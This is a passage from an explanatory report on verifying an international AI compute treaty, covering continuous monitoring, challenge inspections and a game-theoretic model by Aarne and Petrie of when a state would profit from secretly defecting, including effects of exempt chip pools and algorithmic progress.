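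Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, including data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when an anomaly appeared or a member asked. The figures come from a two-day research event and record what negotiators chose, so they don't show whether those choices would work. But the detection times above support this conclusion, since a monthly visit would be too late to stop 100,000 chips from reaching 10^26 FLOP.

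Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that formal challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another and demands access, tend not to happen when the suspect has a powerful ally. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, without an accusation. To keep false alarms from sending inspectors out every week or two, the trigger would probably have to require two kinds of evidence, such as a power alarm and a mismatch in the network records.

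The dataset contains ten clauses that forbid states to obstruct each other's satellites and other national means of surveillance, all in treaties between two states. A compute agreement with an exempt pool would especially need such a clause, because intelligence may be the only regular source of information about that pool.

### Whether cheating first would pay

Even if inspectors can detect a reversal in time, a state may decide that cheating is worth the risk. Aarne and Petrie study this decision with a simple game between two rival powers. Each side can keep to the agreement or defect by secretly breaking it. Once one side detects a defection, it abandons the limits too, and both race to build the most powerful AI. The payoffs are as follows:

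- Each side gets 1 if both keep to the agreement.
- The winner of a race gets *W*, and the loser gets 0.
- With probability *d*, the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI, and both sides get 0.
- If there is no catastrophe, the side that defected first wins with probability *p*.

A state that defects first can therefore expect *W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*. It does better to keep to the agreement as long as:

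*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the status quo and that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, defecting is better than the status quo only if *p*, the defector's chance of winning barring catastrophe, exceeds 1/1.35, or about 74%. Their main text rounds this threshold to 75%, at which defecting would already be very slightly better. If the other side responded fast enough that both started the race level, *p* would be 50% and defecting would be worth only 0.675 times as much as the status quo.

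The next table, calculated from their formula, gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still keep to the agreement.

| Value of winning (*W*) | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | Defecting never pays |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% |

The result depends heavily on *W*, which is the hardest value to estimate. Aarne and Petrie reason that *W* would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they have. They choose 1.5 as a compromise. For the risk of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. Leaders who thought winning was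 worth twice the status quo, and accepted the 10% risk, would defect if their chance of victory were slightly better than even.

If the risk is high enough, defecting is never worthwhile, even for a state that is sure to win the race barring a catastrophe. By the formula, this is true when *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*W*, or one-third when *W* is 1.5. The appendix gives this limit as 1/*W*, or two-thirds, which does not follow from its own formula and makes the agreement look harder to stabilise than it is.

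### Why verification alone may be steadier

Aarne and Petrie expect that in most cases an agreement would be more stable if chips only reported forbidden work than if they blocked it. Under a verification-only design, the other side can abandon the limits as soon as it detects the violation, so the first defector gains little and *p* stays near 50%. Under an enforcing design, a state that had secretly found a way around the locks could use its chips freely while its rival's chips were still restricted. The rival might need a long time to unlock them, and *p* would rise.

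Designs that enforce the limits have advantages that could outweigh this. A government can't abandon the limits on impulse, and if the locks hold, the other side has time to react while the defector builds unrestricted chips. A verification-only agreement can collapse overnight, leaving both sides with large stocks of chips ready for dangerous work. If a few hours of forbidden computing could give one side a decisive advantage, no response would be quick enough, so only enforcement would help. Aarne and Petrie do not think that scenario is plausible at present.

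An agreement could rely on verification for most chips and use licences only to disable missing chips or end a withdrawal on time. Each government would then remain free to respond with the rest of its chips.

### Where the model is too simple

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing the race is probably not as bad as extinction. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on *p* would fall from 74% to 68%, so a state would defect on slightly worse odds. Defection in the model is also all or nothing, but a state might refuse one inspection or misreport a few hundred chips. Agreements can survive small violations if the offender accepts more intrusive inspections for a while, although one hidden data centre will always raise suspicions of others.

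The two sides may not be equally strong either. A country far ahead in AI might have an 80% chance of winning before anyone cheats. With *W* at 1.5, it would join only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 17%, or if its rival offered concessions.

Rapid algorithmic progress is a bigger problem because it shortens the time needed to train a powerful model after a reversal. At first, 10,000 chips would take 293 days to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 98 days after one year and 33 days after two. If detecting the reversal took a month, the time left to respond would shrink from almost nine months at first to a few days after two years.

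Limiting chips does little to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. A state could make such discoveries without breaking any limit on compute and keep them secret. It would then have a better chance of winning a race than its rival realised, so each side might misjudge whether the other had a reason to defect.

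A large exempt pool undermines the assumption that each side will notice the other's defection. In the monitored pool, fast detection might limit the defector's lead to a week. An exempt pool of 20,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 146 days, and if the other side learned of the run only when the finished model appeared, the defector would be almost five months ahead. Aarne and Petrie give no way to convert a lead into a value for *p*, but a five-month lead must raise it more than a one-week lead.

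Giving both sides equal exempt pools would reduce the advantage, but the two militaries might then race each other inside them. If they did, keeping to the agreement would not remove the danger of catastrophe, although the payoff of 1 assumes that it does. If a 5% risk remained, compliance would be worth 0.95 and the limit on *p* would fall from 74% to 70%. If the remaining risk were 10%, as high as in an open race, the limit would be 67%. Smaller exempt pools would lower this risk and shorten the possible lead, but they would give each defence ministry more reason to oppose the agreement.
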